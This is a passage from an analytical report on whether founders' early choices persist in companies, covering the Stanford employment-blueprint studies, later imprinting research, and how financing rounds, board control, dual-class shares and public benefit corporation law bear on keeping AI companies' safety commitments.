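Companies most often changed toward formal procedures. Eight founders had a bureaucratic blueprint, compared with 26 of the later chief executives. Of the 26 companies they led, 12 had started with the engineering blueprint, 8 with one of the unnamed combinations, and none with commitment. Hannan told Rigoglioso (2007), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school, that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company gets larger, but that moving to them from a star or commitment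 blueprint is dangerous.

A company that replaces informal control by colleagues with written procedures has abandoned part of its founder's blueprint, but it may have more rules than before. An AI company whose founders relied on shared norms to keep products safe could make the same change, and the new procedures might protect the original purpose better or worse than the norms did.

Founders can also plan for growth from the start. Companies that began with a bureaucratic blueprint and kept it had low staff turnover, which surprised Baron and colleagues because Silicon Valley employees generally disliked bureaucracy. They speculate that these founders expected growth and hired people who were comfortable with formal systems. One founder wrote an employee handbook as her first task as chief executive and introduced written performance reviews in the first year. Her company had grown little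 by the time of the interview, so these systems had not yet been tested by the growth she designed them for.

### Traces of the founder in later staffing

A company may keep its founder's way of working even when its current leader thinks differently. Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) report in *The Road Taken* that founders' blueprints shaped which personnel policies the first 100 companies later adopted, when they adopted them, and how quickly each appointed its first full-time personnel manager.

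A later analysis from the project found that companies whose founders had favored bureaucracy went on to employ relatively more managers and administrators, especially compared with companies whose founders had favored commitment. According to Hannan and colleagues, administrative staffing at the time of the interview was strongly related to the founder's blueprint but unrelated to the current chief executive's.

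This is some of the project's best evidence for imprinting. A chief executive can adopt a new philosophy much faster than a company can change the jobs, policies and people it has built up. This evidence also shows a weakness in the 60% figure, which measures agreement between two leaders' assumptions rather than between two sets of practices. Some companies may therefore be counted as changed even though they still worked much as their founders intended, or as unchanged even though they did not.

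The researchers also use the staffing result to answer the objection that founders might remember their original plans in a way that fits how the company turned out. They argue that if interviewees were adjusting their answers to match the present, the current chief executive's answers should have matched present staffing better than the founder's did. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule out hindsight. A chief executive may have been describing a company they hoped to build, while a founder looking at a large administrative staff may have concluded that formality was always the plan. Baron and colleagues call their findings on the effects of change "suggestive, not definitive."

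### Failure, listing and market value after a change

Hannan and colleagues next asked whether companies that had changed their blueprint did worse after the interviews. They counted a company as failed if it closed, disappeared, or was acquired in circumstances that observers described as a failure. They read press and analyst reports about each acquisition and scored it from 1 to 5, without knowing the company's blueprint. Most acquisitions did not count as failures. Of the 154 companies with complete data, 28 failed.

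The analysis estimates the hazard of failure, the rate at which companies that are still operating fail in a given month. It adjusts for industry, revenue, venture capital, interest rates and stock market conditions. Changing the blueprint without bringing in an outside chief executive has a coefficient of 1.18 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a hazard about 3.3 times as high (e^1.18). The test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 9 times. For companies that changed the blueprint and also brought in an outside chief executive, the hazard was about 3.1 times as high. Changing the blueprint was associated with more failures, but the familiar "three times" could easily be far too high or too low.

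Bringing in an outside chief executive without changing the blueprint had no appreciable effect on failure. Hannan and colleagues take this as support for their view that changing the terms of employment threatens a company's identity more than changing its leader does. But only 18 companies were in this position, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fourfold increase in the hazard of failure, so the result is weak evidence that replacing a founder is safe.

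The researchers also expected companies that changed their blueprint to take longer to list on the stock market. They found no significant effect among the 119 companies in that analysis, 42 of which listed. This may not hold in other periods, because it was unusually easy for technology companies to list at the time.

After listing, companies that had changed their blueprint grew more slowly in market value, by about 5% per month if they had changed only the blueprint and about 3% per month if they had also hired an outside chief executive. According to the paper's abstract, hiring an outside chief executive also depressed growth, but the detailed results show no significant effect from the appointment alone. There was no clear relationship between blueprint change and market value on the first day of trading.

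Changing the blueprint alone did more damage than changing both. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the leaders who made the original promises break them, while they expect a newcomer to do things differently. If this is right, founders who stay in charge are less free to revise their commitments than their successors are. However, the difference between 5% and 3% is small, and the paper does not test whether it could be due to chance.

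### Which employees left

Changing a company's blueprint could do harm by increasing staff turnover. Baron and colleagues had usable turnover figures from 101 companies for 1991 to 1995. Average turnover was about 13% a year, and it was higher in companies that had changed more dimensions of their blueprint.

The researchers analyzed the square root of the turnover rate, which reduces the influence of a few very high values. In their simplest model, the predicted square root is 2.594 for a company that changed nothing, and each changed dimension adds 0.66. An unchanged company would lose about 7% of its staff in a year (2.594²), and a company that changed all three dimensions would lose about 21% (4.574²), a gap of about 14 percentage points. *Labor Pains* gives the gap as 3.92 points because it squares the difference between the two roots instead of subtracting one square from the other.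 The relationship between changes and turnover remained strong after the researchers allowed for company age, size, venture capital and other factors.

Long-serving employees seem to have accounted for much of the extra turnover. For each dimension that had changed, the share of employees with at least five years' service was about 5 percentage points lower, and the share who had joined in the past six months was about 5 points higher. The researchers had no records of individual departures, so they inferred who had left from the mix of people who remained. If they are right, a company that changes its blueprint loses many of the employees who remember the original and might have defended it.

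New chief executives also appeared to raise turnover, but the effect was not significant after the researchers controlled for blueprint change. In a smaller analysis of 54 companies, higher turnover was followed by slower revenue growth, but blueprint change had no significant relationship with revenue growth after controlling for turnover.

Listing could unsettle staff for other reasons. The founder of a biotechnology instruments company said in an interview that going public had been the company's main goal for six years, and that he worried about motivation once employees could sell their shares. The company was looking for a new goal, such as reaching $100 million. This is only one interview, but it suggests how a listing could displace a company's purpose without anyone deciding to abandon it.

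### Whether changing the blueprint caused the harm

A company in trouble may change how it manages people and then fail because of the original trouble. The 2006 analysis measures the blueprint first and counts only later failures, so the failure can't have caused the change, but a shortage of cash could have caused both the change and the failure.

Hannan's account makes this a serious possibility. He told Rigoglioso that companies sometimes moved to tighter control under pressure from investors, particularly in a financial crunch, and that changes in how they managed employees were often a way to cut costs. The statistical models include revenue and venture capital, but a company can have both and still be about to run out of money. The researchers also lacked revenue figures for 32% of the monthly records and treated the missing figures as zero.

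Hannan and colleagues reply that, apart from industry, revenue and age, which they controlled for, they found nothing that significantly predicted a change of blueprint. They also found no common cause in the interview transcripts. Finally, they argue that if a changed blueprint were merely a sign of a weak company, investors should have noticed at the listing and paid less for the shares on the first day. This last argument doesn't help with the failure result, because most of the evidence on failure concerns companies that had not gone public.

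The problem is harder in the turnover study because the researchers didn't know when each blueprint changed, so high turnover might have prompted a change instead of following it. Baron and colleagues reply that the transcripts contain many complaints that culture changes were disruptive, but no mention of anyone changing the culture to deal with turnover. They also accounted for layoffs, legal and financial turmoil, and executive departures, and the relationship between blueprint change and turnover remained. This makes it more plausible that the changes caused people to leave, but companies did not change their blueprints at random, and statistical controls can't fully make up for that.

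The sample also includes only companies that had survived long enough to reach ten employees and appear in a directory or the business press. If changing a blueprint early often causes a company to fail, many of the companies that changed failed before they could be included, and the 60% figure is too high for startups as a whole.

Finally, some of the detailed comparisons depend on very few companies. *Labor Pains* reports a highly significant rise in turnover when a company moved from the star blueprint to bureaucracy, but the result comes from three annual observations of one company, so it can't support a general rule about the transition.

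### Popular versions of the findings

Rigoglioso reports that companies that altered the founder's blueprint had long-term stock valuations "nearly six times lower". The figure is a projection that Hannan and colleagues made by compounding a 5% monthly difference over 36 months, which gives a ratio of 5.8 between two otherwise identical companies. That ratio applies only to companies that had not also hired an outside chief executive. For those that had, compounding a 3% monthly difference gives a ratio of about 2.9.

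Even the three-year ratio of 5.8 is too high according to the paper's own equation. That figure comes from simple compounding, which assumes that an existing gap between two companies never narrows. The equation multiplies the logarithm of last month's value by 0.98, so about 2% of any gap between the two companies' logarithms fades each month. This reduces the three-year ratio to about 3.6.

According to the same article, bureaucratic and autocratic models lead to the greatest failure rates. But in the 2006 results, companies whose founders chose bureaucracy had a slightly lower estimated hazard of failure than engineering companies, autocracies had a higher one, and neither difference was significant. The article also describes the companies as "founded since 1994", whereas Burton writes that those in the main sample were founded between 1982 and 1994.

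The commitment blueprint has attracted the most enthusiasm. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* calls it "the winner" for predicting a stock market listing, and the 2006 paper estimates that commitment companies listed at about three times the rate of engineering companies. Notes by anzenkodo on *Originals*, a popular book by the psychologist Adam Grant, repeat the claim that no commitment company failed. That is true of the 2006 sample, but it had at most 11 such companies. If each had faced the sample's average 18% chance of failure, there would still have been about a one in nine chance that all 11 survived. The notes also describe failure rates for the star blueprint as "substantial", but star companies had a lower estimated hazard of failure than engineering companies, although the difference was not statistically significant.

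*Hiring for Fit Gets You to IPO* (Walk, 2015) turns the results into advice for investors and founders, and adds that hiring for potential wins over time. That addition refers to star companies, whose market value grew about 6% a month faster than that of engineering companies after listing. But the researchers compared whole blueprints, so their analysis can't separate the effect of hiring for fit from that of the commitment companies' other two practices, trying to make people feel they belonged and relying on colleagues to keep standards up. Founders also chose their own blueprints, so those who chose commitment may have differed in other ways that helped their companies list.

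### From employment to AI governance

Like today's AI companies, the Stanford companies depended on scarce technical staff. Many had venture capital, and employees often held stock options. The evidence that changing the terms of employment drives out early staff probably applies to AI companies better than the exact size of any effect does. But a company with 89 employees can keep much of its culture through personal contact with the founders, which is much harder with several thousand.

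The project's measures would also miss many governance failures. Halden AI, the invented company whose review board stopped delaying launches, could still hire for the same skills, offer the same interesting work and rely on the same informal control. The Stanford researchers would then code its blueprint as unchanged. If Halden instead replaced informal control with formal procedures and gave the review board real power for the first time, they would code the blueprint as changed.

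Legal form and control rights are even further from what the project measured. Hannan and colleagues compared a change of blueprint only with the arrival of an outside chief executive. They did not compare it with the loss of a nonprofit parent, a rewritten charter or a new group gaining the power to appoint directors. Their results give some reason to expect trouble when an AI company changes whom it hires and why, but they don't establish that changing who controls the company would cause less trouble.

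## Later studies of founding teams, jobs and organization design

Later studies look beyond the employment blueprint for lasting founding effects in individual jobs, the range of functions a company has, everyday working arrangements, and what happens after a founder dies. None examines a safety team or a board's legal powers. But a safety team consists of jobs that someone has to create and refill, so some of this work is closer to AI governance than the research on employment blueprints was.

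### What the first holder of a job leaves behind

In 2007 Diane Burton, one of the Stanford researchers, and Christine Beckman published a study of "position imprints", the legacies that the first people in particular jobs leave for their successors. They measured how often successors left, and compared each successor's work background with the norm for that kind of job and with the background of the job's first holder.

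Turnover was lowest among successors who resembled the first holder and had a typical background for the job. When the first holder had an unusual background, all successors left at high rates. People who resembled the first holder tended to stay longer, even if their background was unusual for the job. Burton and Beckman had not expected this, and they concluded that a company's history outweighs the norms of the profession. *Born into chaos* (Motley, Eesley and Koo, 2023) cites the study as evidence that the first person in a role shapes how later holders are expected to behave.

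Suppose an AI company's first head of safety used to investigate aircraft accidents, and built the job around incident reports and the authority to stop work. A machine learning researcher who takes over inherits a job designed around a different background and, based on Burton and Beckman's findings, is likely to leave sooner than another accident investigator would. Safety jobs may be especially prone to this because the field is too young to have a standard background.

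Turnover is only an indirect sign of a job's history. People also leave for better offers, and a disorganized company might hire an unusual first holder and also lose that person's successors. A bigger limitation is that a job has successors only if the company refills it, so the study shows that first holders can shape jobs that continue, but not how often jobs continue after the first holder leaves. High turnover could also weaken a safety post that continues, because someone who stays for eight months has little time to learn which launches to question.

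### Functions missing at the start

Beckman and Burton (2008), in *Founding the Future*, studied how top management teams develop between founding and stock market listing. The founders' experience in functions such as sales or engineering and the functional positions that existed at the start both predicted the backgrounds and positions in the later management team. Founders with narrow experience had trouble adding expertise they lacked, and companies that began with few functional positions were less likely to develop a full set.

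Gaps in a founding team can therefore persist, just as structures can. If the result carries over, an AI company that starts with nobody responsible for safety is less likely to have a senior safety executive when it goes public. This gap might last even longer than one in finance, because a company must produce detailed accounts to go public, which gives it a strong reason to hire finance staff.

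Companies with more complete sets of positions went public faster, while those with broadly experienced founders raised venture capital faster. Beckman and Burton are skeptical of creating "placeholder" positions, which a company fills early and plans to hand to someone more experienced later. For example, an AI company might make a junior researcher head of safety until it can afford a senior one. But Beckman and Burton base their skepticism on how quickly companies reached commercial milestones, which doesn't show whether a placeholder eventually gains authority.

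The results are also correlations. Ambitious or well-connected founders may create more positions and take their companies public sooner, without one causing the other. And counting positions gives the same weight to a safety executive who can stop a launch as to one who can only comment on it.

### Changing practices, stable principles

GitHub, which makes tools for software developers, had no bosses for its first seven years. In 2015 it adopted a conventional hierarchy with managers and standard job titles. The game company Valve also started without managers, and it kept that design for more than two decades. *Adaptation or Persistence?* (Alexy, Poetz and colleagues, 2021) begins with this contrast and then examines eight young software and internet companies in Europe to find out which parts of a company's early design last.

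The researchers interviewed 15 founders in 21 sessions, visited offices and collected documents. In the first interviews, founders used paper cards to lay out how their company worked. The researchers photographed the cards and showed founders the photos in later interviews, which made it harder for the founders to misremember the earlier arrangement.

Alexy and colleagues divided each company's design into five problems: what tasks to do, who does them, how to reward people, how to share information, and how to handle disputes and other exceptions. They also distinguished solutions, such as a weekly meeting, from principles, such as "we should coordinate face to face whenever possible." Of the 40 initial solutions (five at each of eight companies), at most three were still intact after an average of two to three years.

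The principles lasted much better. The researchers identified 121 incidents in which feedback gave founders a reason to reconsider how they worked. Founders held to their existing principles in 65, extended or reinterpreted them in 54, and replaced them in only 2. There is therefore strong evidence of imprinting in these founders' principles, but almost none in their meetings and job descriptions.

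Some of this stability arises because the study treats a principle as persisting when founders extend it. The founders of a company that organized romantic weekends for couples believed that work should be rewarding because it was fun, by which they meant autonomy and learning. After grateful customers began writing to them, they decided that this gratitude was part of the fun too. Counting that as an extension is reasonable, but a company could stretch "responsible development" in the same way until it covered launches that the founders would once have refused. The principle could then be counted as persisting even though it no longer limited what the company did.

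Founders usually changed whatever was closest to the problem. Of the incidents in which people weren't cooperating, 71% led to a new way of handling exceptions. Of those in which work was poorly coordinated, 64% led to a change in how people shared information. In 62% of all incidents, founders changed at most two of the five parts of their organization's design. One founder explained that people try to solve problems with as little effort as possible.

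This helps explain how a company can bypass a rule without anyone intending to weaken it. In the invented example of Halden AI, managers labeled new models "updates" to avoid a board vote. Each manager may only have been trying to meet a launch date, and changing the label was easier than asking the company to reconsider its review process.

### When founders give up a principle

Both companies that replaced their principles had come under severe pressure. One was a data company with about a dozen staff, whose investors had criticized its lack of structure. Its founders introduced scrum, a method that organizes software development into short cycles with fixed roles and meetings, and changed the rest of the company's design to match. The other company had hired short-term contractors to program its app. The app didn't get finished, the company nearly failed, and the founders began working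 much more closely with the developers.

Both teams switched to an approach that someone on the team already knew. Both also revised their account of the past. The data company's founders said they had "always planned to do" scrum but had lacked the time. The app company's founders also blamed a lack of time, but the researchers found that time had never been the problem and that the founders had chosen outsourcing because their only technical founder wanted to keep working on other projects. The Stanford results relied on founders' memories, so similar revisions may have affected them.

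Alexy and colleagues attribute the different responses to how strongly founders believed in a principle and how severe and detailed the feedback was.

| Founders' belief in the principle | Weak feedback | Powerful feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Founders keep it | Founders usually keep it |
| Weak | Founders usually extend it | Founders may replace it |

Only two events support the "may replace it" cell, and the researchers derived the pattern from the same eight companies it describes, so it is a hypothesis that other studies could test. If it holds for AI companies, a safety rule is most vulnerable when the founders are only weakly committed to it, an investor threatens to withdraw, and someone on the team already favors a more conventional approach.

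Founders' strong belief in their principles gives those principles only limited protection. The founders of a media software company replaced none of their principles in 26 incidents. But a later clash with investors over those principles led the founders to leave much earlier than they had planned, and they could no longer defend the principles after that.

The companies were also very small. Several had no employees, and the researchers spoke informally with employees on only two occasions. The study is good evidence of how founders reason while they are still in charge, but none of the eight companies had yet raised large financing rounds, hired hundreds of people or gone public.

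### Whether a later addition can stick

The romantic-weekend company also shows how a rule added after founding can become firmly established. Its two founders had divided their work so cleanly that they saw no need for a way to settle disagreements. When they wanted to recruit a third co-founder with technical skills, they adopted a rule requiring consensus on decisions. This slowed the company down once there were employees to consult, so the founders kept consensus among themselves but let each founder overrule employees in his or her own area.

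So the late addition survived, but in a narrower form. Alexy and colleagues found that later principles could become as taken for granted as the original ones, and that new employees might not be able to tell them apart. *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase* also addresses influences after a company's start, termed "sedimented" imprints. By this reasoning, Anthropic's trust, which was added later, could become as entrenched as a founding choice.

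Founders could fairly easily add a principle where they had none before. An AI company with no settled way of approving releases should therefore find it easier to introduce a safety review than one whose product managers already decide when to launch, because the review would take power away from those managers.

Beckman and Burton's results seem to conflict with this, since companies that lacked a function at the start often failed to develop it. The results may differ because founders can adopt a rule in one meeting, but to add a function they must recruit people whose work they don't know how to judge. A safety rule may therefore be easier to add late than a safety department, but the rule may have little effect without people who can enforce it.

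### When a founder dies or leaves

*Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, co-written by the Wharton professor Danny Kim, uses administrative data on US startups and finds that companies generally became less likely to change after a founder left. The Stanford results fit the opposite view, that founders hold a company to its early choices and their departure makes change easier. In those results, companies with an outside chief executive had changed their blueprints about twice as often as the others.

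Founders don't leave at random, so the researchers also examined founders who died prematurely. A sudden death usually has little to do with whether the company was about to change, so comparing companies that lost a founder this way with companies that didn't gives a better estimate of the founder's influence. Companies that lost a founder were less likely to change, especially if the founder died during a recession. The effect was weaker when the founder had more industry experience, which suggests that some founders do reinforce the status quo.

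Kim's explanation, in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*, is that founders have "the authority and the vision to make the changes from within." Without them, a company may see that it needs to change but be unable to.

The two sets of results may both be right. Boards may hire outsiders to bring about change, whereas founders die whether or not a board wants change. The studies also measure different things. Administrative records are unlikely to capture a leader's beliefs about hiring, or whether a board uses its powers. Together, the studies suggest that losing a founder doesn't by itself lead to change, but that a successor with a mandate to change things might. Whether change helps the business is a separate question, though Ewens and Marx find in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* that venture capitalists improve startups' performance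 by replacing founders.

A safety rule could therefore outlast the founder who wrote it because nobody still at the company has the authority to revise it. That is a weak form of success, since an unchanged rule written for chatbots may become less useful every year if the company now sells systems that act on their own.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, used US Census data that match employees to employers, again focusing on premature founder deaths. Founder departures significantly increased employee turnover, and the effect was stronger in older and larger startups and among employees who had worked alongside the founder for longer. Kim and Kim suggest that employees and founders become better matched over time in their skills, relationships or culture.

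This contradicts the idea that founders matter less as a company grows. The Stanford project, by contrast, found no clear separate effect of a new chief executive on turnover. One possible reason for the difference is that a founder who gives up the top job, unlike one who dies, can stay at the company in another role. The Stanford turnover sample was also small enough to miss a moderate effect.

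If the same companies both change less and lose more staff after a founder's death, they would keep their founding rules while losing the people who best understood them. The two studies don't establish that this happens within individual companies, but it is a plausible way for formal persistence to outlast working persistence. Losing early staff can harm a startup in other ways too. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2021) uses premature deaths among workers to show that employees who join in a startup's first year play a critical role in its performance.

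Former leaders can still influence the people who remain. Bednar and Brown (2024), in *Organizational Ghosts*, call the way this happens "ghostly encounters" and connect it to leaders who come to embody what a group stands for. Staff deciding whether to release a risky model might ask what a departed founder would have done. That could preserve a founding principle without a written rule, but it depends on people remembering the founder in roughly the same way.

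### Founding habits in a changed market

Motley and colleagues examined whether a company's founding conditions affect how well it copes with later change. They used a survey of university alumni covering 1,060 companies founded over several decades. They looked at how unpredictable each company's market was at founding, how varied the founders' professional backgrounds were, and whether the market later became more or less predictable.

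The researchers expected a varied team in an unpredictable market to get used to long debates and cautious, slower decisions. Companies that began this way survived longer if their market became even less predictable. If it became more predictable, they were less likely to achieve a "positive exit", the study's measure of high performance.

This is indirect evidence that founding habits last, because survival and exits are several steps removed from how people make decisions. Founders also chose their own teams, and those who assembled varied ones may have differed in other ways. Still, the results show why it is risky to judge a founding choice by how many surviving companies have it. For example, some AI companies might start with a habit of lengthy debate before each release. That habit may help them while the technology is unpredictable and hold them back once products and customers settle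 down. Lengthy debate could then become rare among listed AI companies even if no company ever abandoned it, because few of the companies that practiced it reached a listing.

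## What financing and charter records show about control

Much of the evidence so far comes from what founders and chief executives said about their companies. Control is better documented, because a company that sells shares has to record who owns them, who elects the directors and who must consent to which decisions. Researchers who have compared thousands of these records find that founders usually start with control of the board and lose it over several funding rounds. Founders with strong bargaining power lose control later or keep it.

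### How a funding round moves power

Suppose the founders of Halden AI, the invented company with a review board, own all 8 million of its shares. The company then sells 2 million new shares to a venture capital firm, giving the firm a fifth of the company. The founders still have 8 million shares, which are now 80% of the total.

The investor usually gets more power than a 20% stake implies. Its preferred stock typically carries protective provisions, which are vetoes over major decisions such as selling the company. The legal scholar Gad Weiss writes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that the lead investor in each major round also tends to take a board seat. To make room, either the company enlarges its board or a founder or earlier investor gives up a seat.

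Halden has to amend its charter to create the new stock and its rights, and the investor can ask for other changes at the same time. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) reports that most startups raise money about every 1.6 years. Companies that listed between 2011 and 2023 did so, on average, five to eight years after their first venture investment. A mission clause from the founding could therefore come up for negotiation three to five times before a listing. Weiss cites an estimate that 85% of startup charters filed in 2022 followed a standard model, so the clause would also stand out.

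A veto can stop a sale, but only the board can start one or replace the chief executive. Research on sales of startups supports this distinction. Where venture investors did not control the board, ordinary shareholders were more likely to receive some money before the investors had recovered everything they were owed, probably because the investors needed other directors' support. A mission guardian that holds only vetoes can likewise block a merger, but it can't order a safety program or remove a chief executive who ignores one.

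After four such rounds, Halden's founders own about 41%, as in the earlier dilution example. The first investor's stake also shrinks, from 20% to about 10%, but investors as a group now own 59%. The table compares the founders' votes under three arrangements.

| Rounds completed | Total shares (millions) | One vote per share | Ten votes per founder share | One share with a fixed 50.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
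| 1 | 10.0 | 80% | 98% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 64% | 95% | 50.1% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 51% | 91% | 50.1% |
| 4 | 19.5 | 41% | 87% | 50.1% |
| 11 | 93.1 | 9% | 48% | 50.1% |

Giving founders ten votes per share slows their loss of control but doesn't prevent it. The founders keep their majority until they own less than one eleventh of the shares, which in this example happens in the eleventh round. A fixed-vote share avoids dilution because the charter gives it a percentage of the total vote instead of a number of votes. The other shareholders divide the same 49.9% no matter how many shares Halden issues. Anthropic's founders hold a share of this type, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

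### Who controls the board, round by round

Ewens and Malenko measured how often investors take over boards. They combined a commercial database with the notices that private US companies file when they sell shares, and classified each director at 7,780 venture-backed startups between 2002 and 2017 as an executive, an investor or independent. They counted executives or investors as controlling a board if that group held more than half the seats, or exactly half while the other group held fewer. They call the remaining cases shared control, and in most of these, independent directors could break a tie.

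After the first venture round, executives controlled 48% of boards, investors controlled 20%, and the two shared control of the other 32%. After the second round, shared control was the most common arrangement, and the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards. When executives lost control, it usually passed to a shared board first and to investors later.

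Dilution explains only part of the shift in control from founders to investors. Ewens and Malenko found that investor control of the board still became more likely with each financing round after they accounted for the size of the founders' stake. Founders who protect their shareholder votes can therefore still give up control of the board in negotiations with investors.

Bargaining power seems to strongly affect who controls a startup's board. Among startups that first raised venture money in 2003, investors controlled about 60% of boards after the second round. For those that began in 2013, the figure was about 25%. Venture capital had become more plentiful, so founders could choose among investors. Amazon's cloud computing service, which arrived in 2006, let some startups rent computers instead of buying them. Ewens and Malenko also found that in the industries that benefited most, investors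 became less likely to control the board after the first major round, compared with other industries.

Training large AI models takes enormous amounts of money, which is roughly the reverse of the cloud computing shock and should strengthen investors' position. But investors have competed fiercely to fund the best-known AI founders, which should weaken it. The data end in 2017, before most of this happened, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

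The sample includes only companies that filed the notices, and these were less likely to be in California and more likely to go public than other venture-backed startups. The study also treats all investors as one side, although a venture fund and a cloud computing supplier may want different things from an AI company.

Independent directors are common in these data, but they are poor evidence about directors appointed to protect a company's mission. Founders and investors choose independent directors to settle disputes between the two sides, and these directors generally stay only as long as both approve. Venture contracts seldom tie board control to performance. Ewens and Malenko describe an earlier study of 213 contracts, in which one tied board control to financial performance and none tied it to non-financial performance, though 19% had provisions triggered by a failure to pay dividends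 or redeem shares. An agreement that gave outsiders more seats if a company missed its safety targets would have almost no precedent.

### Founders and unequal votes at the listing

Many founders have given up the top job by the time their company goes public. In Adams and Ferreira's data on US listings from 2000 to 2025, a founder was chief executive at 38% of companies whose shares carried equal votes and 47% of those with unequal votes. These figures probably overstate how often boards replace founders, because some companies were decades old or had no identifiable founder. Still, companies in the Stanford study often changed the founder's approach under an outside chief executive, so a change of leader before the listing may threaten early choices more than the listing itself does.

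Extra votes do little to keep founders in office after a company lists. Among companies still listed seven years later, about 75% of founders who were chief executive at the listing still held the job if shares had unequal votes, compared with 67% if votes were equal. For technology companies, the figures were 84% and 77%. Among founders who stepped down, those at companies with unequal votes had stayed slightly less time, an average of 5.2 years compared with 5.4. A founder who steps down may keep the votes, so these figures measure who manages the company rather than who ultimately controls it.

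Unequal voting rights were once rare among technology companies but are now close to normal. The finance professor Jay Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 15 companies with unequal votes among the 31 technology listings in the United States in 2025, or 48%. Across all industries, it was 37 of 90, or 41%. Adams and Ferreira, who select companies differently, put the overall figure at about 35%. From 1980 to 2025, fewer than 10% of technology listings had unequal votes. Few technology companies have listed in recent years, with only six in 2022 and nine in 2023, but the proportion with unequal votes has been at least 35% every year since 2017.

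Unequal voting rights have not obviously hurt public investors. Ritter calculates that technology companies that listed with unequal votes between 1980 and 2024 beat comparable stocks by an average of 18.6 percentage points over three years, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the difference, since founders of unusually promising companies are better placed to demand them. Consistent with this, *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports research showing that founders were more likely to control young companies with valuable patents.

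Concentrated votes can make it easier for control to change hands. In a company with equal votes, a buyer who wants control has to buy shares worth a large part of the company's value. If a small block of shares carries most of the votes, the buyer needs only that block. Adams and Ferreira review theoretical models in which this helps a better manager take over. It is also a risk for a company with a public mission, because a single decision by the founders or their heirs could transfer control to someone who doesn't share the mission, unless the charter restricts such transfers.

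### How a company drops its public benefit status

A company that wrote a public benefit into its charter can later remove it, and since 2020 Delaware has not required a supermajority vote to do so. The old threshold was two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock. Justia's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) sets out that threshold for companies becoming public benefit corporations. The section that contained the threshold now covers only mergers with nonprofits.

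*Law applicable to public benefit corporations; how formed* (Justia, 2023) now applies ordinary corporate law to public benefit corporations (PBCs) unless the PBC rules differ. A PBC can delete the public benefit from its charter if the board proposes the amendment, holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, and the company files the new charter. It can also merge into an ordinary corporation.

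If Halden were a PBC with one vote per share, its founders could have blocked a conversion under the old rule as long as they held more than a third of the votes. They would have lost that power in the fifth round, when their stake fell to 33%. Under the current rule, they need half the votes to block a conversion, so they would lose that power in the fourth round. The 2020 change therefore matters less to these founders than dilution does, but it also means that a mission-minded investor with 35% of the votes can no longer block a conversion alone.

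Besides setting a higher threshold or giving someone else a veto, founders can use the charter under the Delaware Code to require more frequent reports on the public benefit, publication of those reports, or certification by an outside body. These terms would make it easier to notice if a company's commitment weakened. All of them are optional, and some companies do give up benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, started as a benefit corporation in Nevada and later dropped that status.

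A listing makes the purpose easier to enforce in one respect, because it lowers the stake shareholders need to sue over how directors balance interests. Under the rule in Counsel Stack's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*, shareholders of a company worth $100 billion need a $2 billion stake before the listing and a $2 million stake after it. Many more people can meet the lower threshold, but they would still have to care enough about the mission to sue, and judges give directors wide discretion.

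Weiss notes that nobody had reported a Delaware suit to enforce a PBC's social mission. The July 2026 case described earlier was about a financing, not a neglected mission.

Venture investors fund PBCs, but not often. Dorff and colleagues, in a 2021 study that Weiss cites, counted 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, mostly by venture capital firms and other typical startup investors. Venture firms made about 50,000 investments over those years, so PBCs received at most 1.4% of them. Lawyers mostly attribute the low share to uncertainty about how courts would treat the form. The count doesn't show whether investors paid less for PBC shares or demanded stronger vetoes, or how many of the companies later converted. Without a conversion rate, well-known examples such as the insurer Lemonade, which went public as a PBC, are weak evidence about whether other companies keep the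 form.

### Weiss's case against structures built for safety

OpenAI and Anthropic went further than PBC status by giving control to people with no financial stake, and OpenAI also capped its investors' profits. Weiss doubts that such structures would protect the public if many AI startups adopted them. The structures reassign formal rights, but people who control money, computing power or scarce skills can still pressure whoever holds those rights.

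In Weiss's main example, the guardians of a small startup care only about the public good. They could add a safety feature that raises a product's value to society by 10 points. The investor threatens to cut off funding, which would close the company, unless it releases the product immediately without the feature. If the company closes, the product's value is zero.

| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Guardians' choice if left alone | Guardians' choice under the threat | Loss to society |
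|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

The loss is greatest when the unsafe version is still better than nothing, because sincere guardians will then give in. Only guardians who refused every compromise would avoid this, but they would also block products that do more good than harm.

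In the example, the investor loses nothing by carrying out the threat. An investor with billions already in the company would lose that money if it closed, so the guardians could sometimes refuse to give in. OpenAI's employees had a more believable threat in 2023 because they could go to Microsoft.

Guardians may also misjudge risks. Weiss distinguishes technical skill, which is understanding how a system works, from policy skill, which is understanding what it could do to society. If an AI selects targets for nuclear missiles, a malfunction would obviously be terrible, but its likelihood is hard to estimate. A music recommender is simple to understand, but its effect on cultural diversity is hard to foresee. Founders nearly always know the technology better than outside directors. If the founders correctly say a product is safe, guardians who distrust their motives may block it anyway.

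This is a good reason to give guardians their own technical staff, but a weaker reason to leave the decision with the founders. The founders' greater knowledge doesn't help the public if they gain from a hasty release.

Profit caps have a similar gap, because investors can gain in ways the caps don't cover. A cloud computing company may care more about selling computing power or getting early access to a model than about the return on its shares. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture units, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones, and a cap would have little influence on the rest.

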